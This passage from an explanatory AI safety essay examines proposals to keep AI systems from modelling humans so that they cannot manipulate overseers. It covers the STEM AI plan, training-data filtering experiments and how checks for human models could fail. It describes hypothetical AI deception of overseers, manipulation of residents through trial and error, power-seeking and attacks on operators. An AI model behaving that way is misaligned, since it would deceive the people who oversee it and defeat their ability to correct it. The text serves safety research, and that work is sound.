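The conversation itself was more about oversight. Overseers can judge only a system's results, such as whether a proposed material is as strong as predicted, or they can also judge how it reasons. Shah came to agree with Garrabrant that feedback on reasoning gives a system a lot of information about people. He guessed that a physics system might get ten times as much information about people with this feedback as without it, though he stressed that he had made up the number. The feedback would hardly matter for a marketing system, because its task is already about people. To keep a physics system ignorant of people, overseers would have to do without most of this feedback. The system would then have to discover how to reason by trial and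 error, and might end up reasoning in ways that nobody understands.

Garrabrant accepts that risk. He answers that it differs in kind from the risk of manipulation, so researchers should look for ways to reduce both, and far fewer of them work on AI without human models. His main concern had also changed since 2019, to whether overseers can tell good behaviour from bad by examining a system's internals. He thinks that with perhaps twenty years of serious work, they might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he sees no hope of telling whether a system that models its overseers does so to help them or to manipulate them. Overseers who forbid all modelling of people need to make only the first distinction.

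Shah and Garrabrant both expect the approach without human models to fail. Shah would put his effort elsewhere because he thinks human oversight will probably work, while Garrabrant knows of no plan that he expects to work. If overseers could reliably detect manipulation, there would be little reason to give up so much usefulness. The case for avoiding human models therefore depends on how strong the reasons are for doubting oversight.

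Shah mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than people would have trouble deceiving them if it knew little about them. But he thought a far smarter system with goals might seek more resources, start investigating the outside world, and quickly learn about the people in it. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on such systems forever. On this view, withholding data about people would be a temporary measure, and developers would have to use the time to find a more lasting solution.

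### Training on science alone

A 2020 proposal called STEM AI turns the idea into a training plan. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use interpretability tools to check that it isn't modelling anything else, so the plan doesn't rely on the choice of data alone. Solving such problems can be valuable. In the conversation Bensinger published, Shah mentions AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as an example of a system that does scientific work without modelling people.

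The plan has several acknowledged weaknesses. A system that thinks only about scientific problems could still build a second system that thinks about people. If the first system became extremely capable, it might come into conflict with people over resources, even without training on human data. It also couldn't help with research on making AI do what people want, because that research is partly about people. The plan could therefore lead to dangerous new technology without any progress towards controlling the next AI system.

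Withholding human data also doesn't remove the general idea of an agent, something that acts to achieve goals. One participant in the discussion suggested that a system might attack its operators without knowing they were human. Garrabrant agreed that thinking about agents in general is dangerous, though less so than thinking about humans. He wasn't sure that a very powerful system could avoid thinking about agents.

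### Filtering a topic out of text

Nobody can yet test these proposals on an AGI, but recent small-scale experiments have tested something similar. Researchers removed a topic from a language model's training text and measured whether the knowledge came back. Most of these researchers want to prevent misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and several used ordinary medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous topics.

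Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. In one version, they removed whole documents about medicine. In a stricter version, they replaced only the medical tokens (words or parts of words) with a placeholder. The strictly filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. The model trained without medical documents did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but lost little in other subjects.

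Retraining can bring the knowledge back, but not easily. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, the strictly filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens of such text as a model whose medical knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of larger models, with 6.9 billion weights. The models still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about it. That is a lot of retraining compared with earlier tests, but the tokens amount to only about 1/1,800 of the original training text, so the result doesn't show that the models would resist retraining on a much larger scale.

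In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training text and also repeatedly paused training to adjust the weights so that the model predicted medical text worse. A model with one billion weights then needed more than 20 times as many medical tokens to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

These results look much better for filtering than the experiments with photographs, where removing people hardly affected how well networks learned tasks about human bodies. The tests probably explain the difference, since general features can be enough to recognize a face but don't reveal which drug treats which disease. If so, filtering should be better at keeping a model from learning what people believe, or customs like shaking hands, than at keeping it from learning to detect a body. But such knowledge would be much harder to filter out than medicine, which fills a limited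 part of the internet, because nearly every text reflects what somebody thought.

Small amounts of human data left in the training set may also teach a model something about people. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

Rathi and Radford also found that a linear probe could distinguish medical from other text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one. In the filtered models, however, it had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. They suspect that these models had learned to separate text like their training data from text unlike it. Similarly, a neural network trained only on Wi-Fi signals from empty rooms might respond to a person only as something unfamiliar. A probe could then detect that someone was present, even though the network had learned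 nothing specific about people.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about the removed topic well, without any retraining, when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer. This is the most worrying result for Kumar and Garrabrant's argument, because a capable system trained without data about people might likewise learn about them from what it reads or observes once it is in use. An additional safeguard, which scrambles how a model processes the topic, largely prevented the models from answering with the help of such passages, but it failed when the researchers combined retraining with passages in the prompt.

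### From presence to beliefs

To deceive someone, a system has to predict what they will believe after a certain event and what they will do because of that belief. Detecting whether they are home, how old they are or how they walk isn't enough to predict either.

A system can influence people without modelling their beliefs. Suppose a heating controller is rewarded for saving energy and tries out different temperatures. It might learn that Anna goes to bed early when the living room is cold, and keep the room cold for that reason, without representing anything she thinks. Enough trial and error could produce effective manipulation. It works much less well for hiding something from overseers, who may switch the system off after the first failed attempt. To succeed the first time, the system would need to predict what they will notice and conclude. Lacking a model of beliefs therefore protects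 people mostly against deceptions the system has not tried before, and less against influence it can learn through repeated attempts.

What would a system have to observe to get from presence to beliefs, if it had only sensors? The effects of its own actions would help. In recordings of a home, the hall light is usually on when someone is in the hall, because people switch it on as they walk in. Suppose that

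P(someone in the hall | light on) = 0.90
P(someone in the hall | do(light on)) = 0.05

where "do" means that the system switches on the light itself, at a moment unrelated to what the residents are doing. A network that only receives recordings may learn the first number. It needs the second to know whether it can lure Anna into the hall, and it can learn that most directly by switching on the light and measuring what happens.

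Even this wouldn't require a model of beliefs, since Anna might come out of habit whenever the light goes on. The system would also need cases in which the facts differ from what she could perceive. Suppose a household robot moves her keys from the hall shelf to the kitchen. Anna will look in the kitchen if she watched the robot move them, but she will go to the shelf if she was in the shower. The keys are in the same place in both cases, so a system that tracks only where things are will get one of them wrong. To predict both, it has to represent where the keys are separately from where Anna last saw them.

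That would be a small step towards representing Anna's beliefs. The network might have learned only a rule about keys, so researchers would have to check whether the same part of it also predicts where she looks for her phone after somebody has moved it. The sensors also have to pick up the relevant facts. A camera could record both the keys and what Anna is facing, but a motion detector could record neither.

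Training on prediction alone would hardly reward this step. A camera that takes ten pictures per second records about 26 million in a month. If the robot moves the keys unseen once that month, and Anna's mistaken belief changes five seconds of her walk, the belief affects 50 pictures, or about two in a million. If the robot is instead rewarded for having the keys where Anna looks for them, its success depends on her belief. In a related point, Shah argued to Garrabrant that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on where its feedback comes from. A sensor-only system that has to get people to do things would have a much stronger incentive to model their beliefs than one that only predicts readings, even if the predictor had far more data.

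### How to check for a human model

Garrabrant's plan and STEM AI both need a way to check whether a system is modelling people. The sensor studies are most useful for showing how such checks can fail. Garrabrant imagined something like looking for mutual information, a measure of how much a system's internals reveal about people. He stressed that this wasn't the right measure, and a participant proposed counting only the information that remains after accounting for physics and other background facts.

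The results from sensors show that a check based on plain mutual information needs some correction, because it would flag even random satellite features and untrained image networks, which carry information about people without having learned any. Testing whether the system uses such information would be more specific. Overseers could replace the pattern for "a person is watching" with the pattern for "nobody is watching" and check whether the system's plan changes, but they would have to find those patterns first.

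The sensor studies also support the concession that models of people can arise unintentionally, at least models of their presence, activity and traits such as age. The studies provide almost no evidence on whether systems also learn to represent people's beliefs, because hardly anyone has tested for this.

None of this helps answer whether developers would accept weaker systems, or whether designs from a system without human models deserve more trust. Researchers could test the second question directly, without an AGI. They could train two systems to design bus networks, give only one of them the reviewers' past ratings, and compare how often reviewers accept a bad network from each. They could use simulated travel times to identify the bad networks.
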